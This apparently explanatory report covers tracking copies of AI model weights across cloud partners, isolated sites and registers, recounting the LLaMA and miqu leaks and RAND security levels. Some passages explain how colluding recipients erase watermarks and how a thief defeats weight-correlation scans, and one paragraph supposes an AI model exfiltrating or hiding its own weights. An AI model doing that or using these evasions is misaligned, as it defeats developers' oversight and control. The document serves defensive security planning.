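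#### Locations and end dates

The regions that customers can choose give outsiders a little evidence about where copies are. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* lists three kinds of address. Requests to a regional address always run in the named region, so that region must hold a loaded copy. A multi-region address can use any region within one area, either the United States or the European Union, and a global address can use any region with free capacity. Regional addresses serve only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. For newer models on Google Cloud, the public evidence therefore narrows the location no further than the United States or the European Union.

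Google also sets the retirement dates for the Claude models it manages, and these can differ from Anthropic's. Foundry follows Anthropic's schedule. Google could therefore keep running a model for months after Anthropic withdrew it from its own service, and a record based only on Anthropic's schedule would wrongly list Google's copies as gone. The delivery contract should set the date on which a provider must stop serving a model and a separate date by which it must delete the files.

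### Isolated facilities

Some governments want to run models on systems that no outside network can reach, for everyday work as well as testing. Some companies want the same for trade secrets or medical records. As with classified testing, a copy of the weights has to be placed on the isolated system.

Delivery creates copies. Someone writes the weights to an encrypted drive or sends them over a one-way link. The receiving staff copy them to storage inside the facility, and the serving machines cache and load them. The drive still holds a complete set, and the computer that prepared it may too. Each of these copies needs an entry in the map with an end date. A drive that has been plugged into a classified machine will probably never leave the facility, which may have to destroy it.

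After delivery, the developer cannot revoke access by cancelling a key or see usage figures, as it can elsewhere. The operator can switch off any safety classifiers delivered with the weights. An improved version of the model has to be delivered the same way as the first, and the old one stays on site until the operator removes it. The operator may not be allowed to disclose which building holds the copies, but the developer can still record that there is one site, who its custodian is, what was delivered and when.

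The developer can also work out the maximum number of copies that could be loaded at once without seeing inside the facility, if it knows how many accelerators are there. It divides their total memory by the size of the build. A facility with 32 accelerators of 80 GB each has 2.56 TB of memory, enough for two copies of the invented model's 1 TB build. This limit doesn't apply to stored copies, since a single disk can hold several.

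### Partners that adapt the weights

Under its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft holds rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Its rights to "research", meaning the confidential methods behind the models, were to end in 2030 or when an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. That earlier end date does not apply to model weights, inference code or fine-tuning code, which the agreement does not count as research. It does apply to models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use.

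Microsoft may also pursue artificial general intelligence on its own. The 2025 terms set limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so. The April 2026 amendment made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive but kept the 2032 date.

Microsoft could hold rights to a model's weights without ever having downloaded a copy. But a partner with the weights, the fine-tuning code and permission to build on both can make new versions whenever it likes, so OpenAI could have an accurate list of everything it delivered and still not know how many close equivalents exist. A developer should require such a partner to report adapted versions as well as the original, and to agree to delete them on the same terms.

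Announcements about such partnerships often omit the facts needed to map model weights. Morange records that in June 2026 Google announced a collaboration with Apple to expand Private Cloud Compute, the servers on which Apple runs AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Google described its contribution as security technology, including confidential computing, which shields data while a processor works on it. That description leaves open whose weights run on the machines, who holds the keys and who can delete the files, though the two companies have presumably settled all three points in their contract.

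### Two leaks

The two best-known leaks of language models both followed a developer's decision to give someone the weights, though discussions of stolen weights focus mostly on break-ins.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It shared the weights only with researchers who applied, were approved, and agreed to use them solely for non-commercial research. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there was no central server that Meta could get shut down. At 16 bits per parameter, the largest model takes up 130 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop's drive.

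Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get round its approval process, and it asked websites to remove copies. It kept its policy of sharing models with researchers, and in July 2023 it released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download. Nobody has publicly established who posted the LLaMA files. It may have been an approved researcher, or someone who got them from one, perhaps without permission. Many recipients had identical files, so nobody could identify the source from the files alone.

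The second leak began on 28 January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that it answered much like the models of Mistral, a French developer, and did unusually well on tests for a model that anyone could download. Some suspected a leak and others an imitation. Three days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had built that model by further training Meta's Llama 2, and had distributed it fairly openly.

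Mensch did not name the customer or the employee, or explain how Mistral had identified them. Mistral may have used the watermark, checked a short customer list by hand, or received a confession. The company did not press for removal of the files, and Mensch suggested on the model's page that the uploader might consider giving credit.

The leaked files contained only low-precision versions of the model, small enough for hobbyists to run at home. Other users soon converted them back to 16 bits, which could not restore the lost precision but let people fine-tune the model with ordinary tools. The map should therefore list a customer as a custodian even if that customer receives only a low-precision version.

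These cases are better evidence of where to look for leaks than of how often today's partnerships will produce them. Both models went to recipients who faced little scrutiny, and neither developer treated the weights as its most valuable secret. A cloud company with its own security teams and a contract worth billions has far stronger reasons to be careful. But the miqu leak required only one employee with access to the file, and a large cloud company probably has many more employees than Mistral's customer did.

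### Marking each recipient's copy

A developer can trace a leaked copy by hiding a different mark in each recipient's weights before delivery. It can then read the mark in the leaked file and look up the recipient. Brown and colleagues tested a 128-bit mark, which is more than long enough. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 recipients, leaving 118 to repeat the recipient's number so that it survives some damage.

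The developer can give each cloud partner its own mark, so that a leaked file can be traced to a company, or use a different mark for each region, which narrows the leak to a region but requires preparing more versions. A mark added before delivery can't identify the machine or person behind a leak, because every copy the partner loads in that region carries the same bits. To trace a leak that far, the partner would have to add its own marks or keep good logs.

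Recipients who cooperate can weaken a mark. Suppose each recipient is assigned a random 128-bit number, and each bit is stored in its own small group of weights. Two recipients who compare their copies will find about 64 bits that differ, and can scramble those. They can't detect the other 64 bits, which are the same in both copies, so those survive. Any other given recipient has only a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance (about 1 in 18 billion billion) of matching all 64, so the developer could still accuse the right pair. With ten cooperating recipients, only about one bit in 512 would be the same for all of them, so too few of the 128 would survive to identify anyone. This is a simplified picture, and watermarking specialists have better codes, but enough cooperating recipients can defeat any code.

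A single thief may be able to make the mark harder to read by heavily compressing the weights, fine-tuning them for a long time or adding noise to them, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality. Distillation probably removes the mark altogether, since the new model has new weights. Cloud providers may also damage a mark by accident when they convert the weights for their own chips, so the developer should check that it can still read the mark afterwards.

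The mark also doesn't conclusively prove that a file leaked from a particular partner. The partner can answer that the developer had the same marked file before delivery and that the thief might have stolen it then. The developer can reduce this doubt by deleting its copy of the marked file after delivery and keeping only the number. It should also mark its own copies, since otherwise an unmarked leaked file could have come from the developer or from a recipient who erased the mark.

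Marking a copy changes its weights slightly, which also changes the fingerprint that external testers can use to check which model they have. A developer that wants both marks and fingerprints has to publish a fingerprint for every marked version and show a trusted party that the versions differ only in their marks.

### Moving weights abroad and using them from abroad

A developer can serve users in another country by placing a copy of the weights there, or by keeping the copy at home and sending only text across the border. Users may not notice the difference, but export law treats the two quite differently because only the first puts the weights under another country's jurisdiction.

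US export rules apply to sending controlled technology or software out of the country, and they can apply to showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside it. A developer that stores weights in its own data centre abroad has exported them, just as if it had delivered them to a foreign company. The US Commerce Department has taken the view in advisory opinions that a provider does not export software by letting a foreign customer run it on the provider's computers, as long as the customer does not receive the software. Sanctions and other rules can still forbid serving a particular customer or country, even if the weights stay in the United States.

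For most of AI's history, no export control specifically targeted model weights. The US government first sought information about them through an October 2023 executive order. As VentureBeat noted, the order required developers of the most powerful models to report who owned and possessed the weights and how they were protected. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

A few days before that, the Commerce Department had published a rule that did control weights, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule is best known for limiting chip exports, but it also created a control category, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sending these weights abroad would have required a licence, with exemptions for many transfers by companies based in the United States and 18 close allies.

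File size would not have told a developer whether its model was covered. A common estimate of training operations is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Training the hypothetical 1-trillion-parameter model would cross 10²⁶ operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens if it used every parameter for each token, or about 167 trillion tokens if it used only a tenth of them. In both cases the trained 16-bit weights would take up 2 TB.

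Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, so developers never had to run their fleets under it. The rule remains the clearest example of what a location-based control on weights would require a developer to know, namely the country of every copy, the nationality of the company that holds it, and the amount of computing used to train the model.

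Under the general US export regulations, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad does not count as an export if it stays encrypted from end to end, nobody gives a third party the means to decrypt it, and the storage is not in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. An encrypted backup in a friendly country could qualify. It would be much harder for a serving region there to qualify, because its machines have to decrypt the weights to use them. This is another reason to record the key's location beside each encrypted file.

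A map that names only cloud regions may also lack the detail needed to check compliance with export rules. A provider allowed to use any region with free capacity needs copies ready in several countries. Before delivering the weights, the developer should give the provider a list of permitted countries, and the provider should agree to ask the developer before adding a country. Each copy is subject to the export rules in force on the day it moves, so the record should include that date.

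### The invented model with its partners

The developer of the invented model now signs agreements with two cloud companies. Each company runs the model as its own service, with 50 loaded copies in each of four regions. Each loaded copy fits on one machine, which also caches the 1 TB serving build on its disk. With one stored copy per region, each region has 101 copies and each company has 404. A government runs the model on four machines at one isolated site, with one stored copy, four cached and four loaded.

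| Invented model | Stored copies | Cached copies | Loaded copies | All copies | Sites | Custodians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total at release | 178 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,178 | 8 | 2 |
| First cloud partner | 4 | 200 | 200 | 404 | 4 | 1 |
| Second cloud partner | 4 | 200 | 200 | 404 | 4 | 1 |
| Isolated site | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Added by partners | 9 | 404 | 404 | 817 | 9 | 3 |
| New total | 187 | 1,404 | 1,404 | 2,995 | 17 | 5 |

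The figures are based on four assumptions: none of the partners uses a building already on the map, the government's tester does not already hold a copy, everyone deletes the files used for delivery, and the partners can use the developer's existing build. A cloud company with its own chips would need a different build, and might keep both.

The partners increase the number of copies by 38 per cent, the number of sites from 8 to 17, and the number of custodians from two to five. When the developer's own traffic doubled, it added 2,000 copies but no sites or custodians. The nine copies at the isolated site are a tiny share of the total, but they may be the hardest to account for because the developer cannot see any of them.

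A third cloud partner of the same size would add another 404 copies, four sites and one custodian. It would probably hold more than one model. Amazon, for example, has named seven OpenAI models. If it stored one copy of each in four regions, a number chosen only for illustration, it would have 28 stored copies before anyone loaded one. Each later release would add four more until someone deleted an older model.

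## Building a register of copies and finding the missing ones

The count of the invented model's copies, 2,995 so far, was easy to keep because each copy was recorded as it appeared. A developer that starts late has to find copies that are already spread across several companies. It needs a register, a maintained list of every copy with its location, custodian, form, purpose and end date. It also needs a way to estimate how many copies are missing from the register.

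### Duties to keep a register

The European Union has the most specific rule. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models adequately against cyberattack. *Recital 115*, one of the act's explanatory notes, lists accidental leaks and theft among the dangers, and securing the weights among the possible remedies. The act leaves the details open, but developers can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice written by independent experts.

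In an appendix to the code, signatories commit to keeping "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored", with the aim of "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters" (full text reproduced in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). The code uses "parameters" to mean weights.

Read literally, the commitment is to list places rather than individual copies, so a storage system holding 84 checkpoints could take up one line. It is hard to see how a developer could account for all copies with such a list. The wording covers cached copies on local disks but not copies loaded into memory. The appendix has other measures for weights in use, such as decrypting them only into memory that doesn't keep its contents.

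The appendix applies to "unreleased" parameters, a term the code's glossary doesn't define. Under the main text of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories protect a model until its parameters are available for public download or securely deleted. A model that customers can use only through an API therefore most naturally counts as unreleased, and the developer has to maintain its register until the last copy is deleted.

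Models less capable than at least one downloadable model are exempt. The code applies this comparison separately to each version of a model, so an early checkpoint could be exempt when the finished model is not. A closed model can become exempt when somebody releases a more capable downloadable model. The developer should still keep exempt copies in the register, marked as exempt, because the comparison depends on test results that may change.

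Signatories may replace the registry with another measure that achieves the same aim. They have to justify the change in the report they send to the Commission's AI Office on each model. The report describes the developer's security measures but doesn't have to include the registry or the number of copies.

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the registry commitment. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. Developers who haven't signed must still comply with the act, but they can show compliance in other ways.

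#### Enforcement

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission sent its first requests for information that month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that they had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests three days later and describes two sets. One asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The other asked an unstated number of developers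 about safety and security, including how they guard models against physical, human and AI-related risks. If that account is right, the Commission may have questioned far fewer than 30 companies about security.

The Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that a request does not in itself establish a breach. The Commission hasn't published its questions, so outsiders can't tell whether it asked about registers of copies. Incorrect or incomplete replies can themselves lead to a fine, Mondaq explains, so a developer with a poor register would find such a question risky to answer.

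A register also saves time after a theft, because it helps the developer work out which of several thousand copies the thief reached. Signatories have only five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the exfiltration of its weights, starting when they learn that the model was involved. Their first report has to set out the chain of events as far as they know it.

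#### Other rules

American state laws are less specific, and neither California's nor New York's requires a list of copies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes and transfers. They must report a theft of weights to the state only if it results in death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident.

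The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers AI systems of all kinds. One of its 13 principles is "Identify, track and protect your assets", according to Hunton's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide*.

RAND's SL2 requires a developer either to prevent unauthorised copies or to search for them regularly. A separate RAND list of controls for deployed models includes a central inventory of models in production. An inventory of only those models would omit checkpoints and test copies, which make up most of the invented model's stored copies.

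A government registry of models is different from a register of copies. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes one in which developers would describe each model's size, training and security standards, and check the entry twice a year. Each model would have one entry, however many copies of it existed.

### The owner and the fields

One person should own the register and have the authority to get answers from every team that makes copies. That person should not run research or products, since those teams have the most to gain from making extra copies without waiting for permission. The EU code recommends a similar separation, in which the executive who monitors a model's risks is not also responsible for research or product development. The register's owner also needs a named contact for each source of copies, including backups, outside testers and the archive.

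The table gives a set of fields, with an invented entry for the stored copy on one of the test clusters.

| Field | Invented entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 172 | Linking logs and files to the register |
| Version and parent | Finished weights, from the last checkpoint | Finding every descendant of a version |
| Form, precision and size | Stored, 16-bit, 2 TB | Judging what a thief could do with it |
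| Site, country and storage path | Training site, test cluster 1 | Finding it, and checking export rules |
| Custodian | The developer | Knowing whom to ask |
| Purpose and requester | Safety tests, head of testing | Deciding whether anyone still needs it |
| Dates created and moved | 3 March, never moved | Applying the rules in force that day |
| End date | 30 June | Prompting its deletion |
| Key location | Company key service | Knowing who could decrypt it |
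| People and programs with access | 12 people, 2 programs | Tracing a leak |
| Hashes and any hidden mark | One hash per file, no mark | Recognising the copy elsewhere |
| Last confirmed, and how | Yesterday, by storage scan | Judging how far to trust the entry |

Without the last field, readers can't tell a copy that a scan found yesterday from one that a partner mentioned two years ago. Closed entries should stay in the register because an investigator may need to know where copies used to be, and signatories to the EU code must keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years.

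A complete register would also be useful to a thief, who could look up the worst-protected copy instead of searching for it. This is presumably why the code calls for a "secure" registry. The developer can reduce the risk by letting each team see only its own entries, logging every search and keeping encryption keys elsewhere. Doing without a register would give the developer only limited protection, because an intruder with time to search may find the copies that the security team has forgotten.

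### Recording copies as systems create them

People will not fill in a form for every copy, especially at a company like ByteDance, where engineers rearranged checkpoints nearly 35,000 times in six months. The programs that save checkpoints, convert builds and move files should therefore write the register entries automatically.

A program that makes a copy of the weights should first open a register entry marked "pending", then make the copy, then check it and mark the entry "confirmed". If the program crashes halfway, the register still shows that a partial copy may exist. If the program made the copy before opening the entry, a crash between the two steps could leave an unrecorded copy.

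The developer can enforce registration by making its storage reject large files that arrive without an entry number. Its key service can also refuse to issue an encryption key for a new copy until that copy has an entry. However, somebody can duplicate an encrypted file without decrypting it, as automatic backups often do, and the key service will have no record of the duplicate. Portable drives, such as those for isolated facilities, need a manual entry, and preferably two people should sign for each drive.

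Loaded copies start and stop too often to have individual entries. The shared machine pool described earlier took machines back from one service about 260 times a day, and opening and closing an entry each time would soon make the register unreadable. Instead, one entry can cover all the loaded copies at a site, listing the build they use, their current number and a limit on that number. Scheduling software supplies the current number and raises an alarm if it exceeds the limit. Each of the invented developer's own regions runs 200 loaded copies at peak, so the limit for each might be 220.

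Cached copies can share an entry in the same way, but the entry should link to a list of machines, because the build stays on a machine's disk after the machine leaves the service.

### The invented model's register

Since the last tally, the three test clusters and the government tester have restarted their seven loaded copies for another round of tests. The developer also checked its entries and found that one of the 168 listed checkpoint copies did not exist. The backup job at the second site had failed before writing anything, and nobody had noticed.

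| Invented model | Custodian | Sites | Stored | Cached | Loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training site, including the test clusters | Developer | 1 | 88 | 0 | 6 |
| Second site, for backups | Developer | 1 | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| Five serving regions | Developer | 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Government tester | Tester | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First cloud partner | First cloud company | 4 | 4 | 200 | 200 |
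| Second cloud partner | Second cloud company | 4 | 4 | 200 | 200 |
| Isolated site | Government operator | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 5 custodians | 17 | 186 | 1,404 | 1,411 |

The register covers 3,001 copies in 216 entries. Each of the 186 stored copies has its own entry, and the other 30 entries cover the cached and loaded copies, one for each form at each site.

The developer can check 2,182 of the copies on its own systems. It has to rely on other organisations for the remaining 819, which are a little over a quarter of the copies but occupy 10 of the 17 sites. The register should show this difference and include a line for research storage marked "not yet searched". Otherwise a reader could mistake 3,001, the number of copies the developer has recorded, for the number that exist.

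### Comparing the register with other evidence

A program that writes register entries can record copies incorrectly or miss them. The developer therefore needs to compare the register with evidence from other sources, though each of these can also miss copies.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Storage scans | Files on connected disks and in object stores, including renamed ones | Memory, drives in a drawer, encrypted files that the scanner can't open |
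| Access and key logs | Who read or decrypted the weights, and when | Duplicates of encrypted files |
| Network records | Large transfers, especially to outside addresses | Transfers hidden among training traffic, small compressed files |
| Storage bills | Total space in use, often including snapshots | What the space contains |
| Scheduler lists | Loaded copies in the official service | Copies that someone started by hand |
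| Partner reports | Copies on machines the developer can't inspect | Copies the partner doesn't know about |

A large developer could automate the comparison for its own storage and run it every night. Partners might report monthly. At least every six months, signatories to the EU code must review which people and programs may access the weights. If that review were the only check, a copy made the day after it could go unnoticed for half a year.

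When a scan finds a copy with no entry, the developer should first block access to it and save the logs, because deleting it immediately could destroy the evidence of who made the copy and who has read it since. Once investigators know this, the owner can delete the copy or give it an entry. The investigators should also find the program or habit that produced the copy, because it may otherwise produce another.

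A register entry with no matching copy gets less attention, because a missing copy seems harmless. Often someone has deleted the file and forgotten to close the entry, or a backup has failed, as in the example. But someone may also have moved the file, so the entry should stay open until the logs show what happened.

Loaded copies that answer few requests are worth checking separately. The last checkpoint that OpenAI shut down after the Hugging Face attack was one of these. Sorting the scheduler's list from least to most traffic would put such a copy at the top.

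#### Common failures

Some failures are likely enough that a developer should look for their signs without waiting for a scan to find the files.

| Failure | How it happens | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten snapshot | The storage system photographs a disk every night and keeps the images after someone deletes the files | The space in use exceeds the total size of the visible files |
| Automatic replication | An engineer saves weights in a folder that the system duplicates in a second region | Storage use jumps in two regions on the same day |
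| Departed employee's storage | The company closes the person's account but not their disk or cloud folder | The listed owner is no longer in the staff directory |
| Failed deletion | The job stops halfway, or the store hides the file and keeps an older version | Someone has closed the entry, but storage use has not fallen |
| Unchanging partner report | The partner sends last month's figures again | The numbers stay the same after a new release or a change in traffic |

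RAND cites a 2023 incident that combined several of these problems. Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data. They had meant to share some open AI models through a cloud storage link, but the link opened the whole storage account, which included backups of two former employees' workstations. No one had stolen a frontier model, but 38 TB would hold 19 copies of the invented model's 16-bit weights.

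Partner reports are the hardest to check. The developer can ask for a timestamped list generated by the partner's software and request a count at a time it chooses. It can also send the partner a random number and ask for a hash of that number combined with the weights. A correct and prompt reply shows that the partner has at least one copy, but not how many, since a single copy could answer for all four regions. It also can't rule out unreported copies. For that, the developer has to rely on the contract and on an auditor with access to the partner's systems.

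### Recognising a copy

A storage scan has to tell weights from other large files. The simplest way is by hash, the fingerprint that testers use to check which model they have. A hash is commonly 256 bits long. At that length, the chance that any two of a billion different files share a hash is about 1 in 10⁵⁹, so accidental matches are not a practical concern.

Hashing this much data is slow but feasible. At 2 GB a second, one program would take about 17 minutes to hash the invented model's 2 TB set and nearly two weeks to hash all its checkpoints. A hundred programs running in parallel could finish the checkpoints in a little over three hours, if the storage can supply the data that fast.

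A digital signature adds proof of origin. The developer combines the hash with a secret key to make the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the developer approved that exact file. Serving machines can then refuse to load weights without a valid signature. RAND recommends hashes, checksums and signatures to detect tampering with weights. They do less to control copying, because a stolen copy is identical to the original and its signature is just as valid.

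Searching by hash also misses every copy that isn't identical. If the invented developer searched everywhere for the hashes of its finished 16-bit weights, it would find only 5 of the 186 stored copies: the original set, the three on the test clusters and the government tester's. It would miss the 14 copies of the 8-bit serving build and the 167 checkpoints, which differ from the finished weights and mostly from one another. Splitting the same weights into a different number of files or encrypting them with a new key also changes the hashes.

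Recording new hashes every time a program saves a checkpoint or makes a build helps a scanner recognise more copies. The hypothetical model has 84 checkpoint versions, one finished set of weights and one serving build, so it needs 86 sets of hashes. With these, a scanner could recognise all 186 stored copies if it could read them unencrypted. It would still miss a version that someone had converted privately.

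A scanner can catch private conversions by comparing the weights themselves. It might take 10,000 numbers from one layer of a suspicious file and the 10,000 in the same positions in the original, then calculate how closely they correlate. Unrelated models should give a correlation near 0, usually between -0.02 and 0.02. An 8-bit version should give one close to 1 because rounding barely changes the numbers. A lightly fine-tuned version normally would too.

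This comparison works only if the scanner can read the file's format, so it fails on encrypted files and unusual kinds of compression. A careful thief can also defeat it by reordering the numbers within one layer and reordering the next layer to match, which moves almost every number but leaves the model's answers unchanged. The comparison is good at finding copies that researchers have converted for convenience, and those are probably far more common.

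### Testing how much a search misses

A search may find nothing because there are no unrecorded copies or because the search is poor. To tell which, the developer can plant test files. Someone outside the search team hides, say, 20 files in places where staff might leave weights, such as a snapshot, a shared research folder or the disk of a retired server. The files should contain random numbers in the usual weight format, so that the test doesn't create more real copies. The same person adds the files' hashes to the scanner's list and converts some of the files to test whether the scanner detects those too.

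If the team finds 18 of the 20, its search detects about 90 per cent of such files, though with so few files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 per cent. Even finding all 20 would not prove that the search detects every file, since one that detects only 86 per cent would still find all 20 about once in 20 attempts.

Planted files can also help detect intruders and test security. From SL3 upwards, RAND calls for honeypots, decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them, and a file that looks like weights is a natural choice. At SL4, it adds deliberate manual and automated attempts to smuggle weights out. The EU code has signatories set up alerts for copying to devices the company doesn't manage, which a tester can check by copying a dummy file to a private laptop.

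#### Two independent searches

Planted files test a search only in places where someone thought to put them, and real copies may be elsewhere. A developer can estimate how many real copies are still unfound by running two separate searches and checking how many copies appear in both. Biologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the first catch and counting the marked fish in the second.

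estimated total = copies found by first search × copies found by second search ÷ copies found by both

Suppose one team searches a developer's research storage and finds 40 copies. A second team finds 35, of which 28 were also in the first team's list. The second team therefore found 28 of the first team's 40, or 70 per cent. If it found 70 per cent of all the copies, and that came to 35, there must be 50 in total:

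40 × 35 ÷ 28 = 50

The teams found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different copies, so about three are still missing. The estimate is rough with numbers this small. A standard formula gives a margin of about four copies either way, so between zero and seven copies could be missing.

The developer should also check how many of the 47 copies were in the register before the searches began. If 42 were, the register was about 89 per cent complete, and the other five show which programs or teams fail to write entries.

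The calculation works only if finding a copy in one search makes it neither more nor less likely to turn up in the other. Two teams with the same scanner will tend to find the same easy-to-find files, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If one team searches only the cloud and the other only the developer's own buildings, the lists won't overlap at all and the formula will require dividing by zero. The teams should cover the same places by different methods. One could scan the storage for weights, while the other works from bills, logs and interviews with staff. Neither should see the register or the other's results until both have finished, and nobody should create or delete copies in the meantime.

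The method undercounts when copies are deliberately hidden. Suppose a researcher has hidden another 20 copies so well that neither team could find them. The two searches would still find 40 and 35 copies, with 28 in common, and the estimate would still be 50 when the true number was 70. The formula only accounts for copies that each search had some chance of finding but that both happened to miss.

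The EU code's definition of insider threats covers people and AI models, including a model that exfiltrates its own weights. A developer that uses AI agents to search its storage should therefore not let a model run both searches for its own copies. If a person or model deliberately hides copies, records made during copying are more useful than a later search, provided that whoever made the copy could not alter the records.

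## Keeping weights in fewer places

A developer that makes fewer copies has fewer to guard, record and search for. Security researchers have proposed rules on where developers may keep weights, and the strictest would confine weights to isolated buildings with no internet connection. Stricter rules make it harder to offer a model to the public. Other researchers accept that a popular model will have many copies and try to make each one useless outside approved machines.

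### RAND's storage rules

At SL1, RAND expects most copies to be stored with ordinary cloud providers, encrypted with keys of at least 128 bits. A log records who opens the copies, and the developer trusts its employees to keep them on company systems. SL2 bans copies on laptops and other local devices, raises the key length to 256 bits, and puts every key in a key management system so that nobody keeps one in a readable file.

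SL3 is the first level at which employees can't freely copy the weights. The developer keeps them in "a small number of centrally managed locations", perhaps with separate copies for training, research and production. RAND doesn't give a number. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve any deliberate copying. At most 20 people may have the ability to make copies. Each approval covers a fixed number of copies, so a single approval could presumably cover up to 220 loaded copies in a region, and the developer wouldn't need a new one every time a machine restarts.

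SL3 also prohibits storing weights on hardware shared with other organisations and giving any third-party service access to the weights. Read literally, this would stop a cloud company from running the model as its own service, as Amazon does with models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Researchers lose direct access to the weights at this level. They can instead call functions that the security team has checked, work in a room without outside connections, or run any code they like on a server that limits how much data comes out. Popular software for debugging and interpretability research doesn't meet these restrictions because it needs to read everything. For the limited server, RAND suggests a limit of 1 GB per month for each of up to 50 accounts. It also advises designers to assume that a tenth of the weights' size or less could be enough for a thief.

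One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take out 100 GB, a tenth of the invented model's 1 TB serving build, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in two months. The allowance is therefore a good defence against one bad employee but not against a break-in that reaches the whole research team.

At SL4, the developer may keep weights only in one or more "protected setups", each of which can be anything from a single machine to an entire data centre. Each setup has a few defined connections to the outside world, and hardware such as a low-capacity cable limits how much data can leave. RAND gives the example of a total limit of 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. Nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the machines. RAND suspects that standard cloud services could not meet these rules, although a more specialised service might.

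The experts whom RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and almost harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to it. Judging by the invented model, each side may be right about a different use. Many research clusters could operate under an annual limit of 50 GB for a 1 TB model, but a public service could not. A token is roughly 4 bytes of text, so a loaded copy that writes 5,000 tokens a second sends out 20 KB a second and would reach the limit in 29 days. A serving region at peak load would reach it in less than four and a half hours.

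A looser limit would still slow a thief down. If the link out of a region could carry only the 3.2 MB a second needed for answers at peak, sending 1 TB of weights would take 3.6 days, compared with 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit connection. Users would get no answers meanwhile, so somebody would notice. A thief who hid the weights in 1 per cent of the traffic would need about a year, giving the developer that long to find the leak. Compressing the weights heavily would shorten both times.

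At SL5, weights stay on a completely isolated network unless they are in production use. RAND concluded in 2024 that developers needed more research before they could serve users at this level. Developers also may not keep any spare means of recovering a key. This removes the emergency access that some operations and legal staff have today, but losing a key makes the copy it protects unrecoverable, even if that copy is the only backup. Because security takes priority over keeping the service running, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

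The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and disagreed more about each level above. Some considered the SL3 measures enough to stop any attacker. Others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. If either group is right, the extra spending on SL4 and SL5 would add little security. The measures most likely to slow research and hamper collaboration were the most controversial.

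### Weight enclaves and secure inference centres

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for buildings and networks at SL5 describes a network with no outside connections and no part that the public can reach. The network can link several sites, including remote offices, through encrypted lines, but every site has to meet the standard's full physical security requirements. The weights stay in enclaves within this network. Each enclave is inside a single facility, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

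The draft lets a developer build any number of enclaves, so it doesn't directly limit the number of copies. But each enclave needs shielding against stray radio signals, entrances with two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people present whenever anyone is inside. The expense would probably keep the number of enclaves small.

Carrying data on drives would be a serious obstacle to training one model in several buildings. Groups of accelerators normally exchange gradients at every step, which means 8,640 times a day if a step takes ten seconds, while a courier might make one delivery a day. Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative example of reinforcement learning in which sites exchange gradients once a day by drive. They also ask for evidence on whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by the most capable states, since secure links might make the drives unnecessary.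 Until that is settled, a developer planning for SL5 has a strong reason to build one very large training site instead of several smaller ones.

The draft leaves out public serving because its main use case is a developer close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a developer to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Internal use also requires much less outgoing data, because the enclave can discard the model's intermediate reasoning and send out only conclusions, or a plan for an experiment that weaker models outside then carry out. Since lower-risk models can run outside the enclaves, a developer could keep its newest model inside and sell an older one from ordinary data centres.

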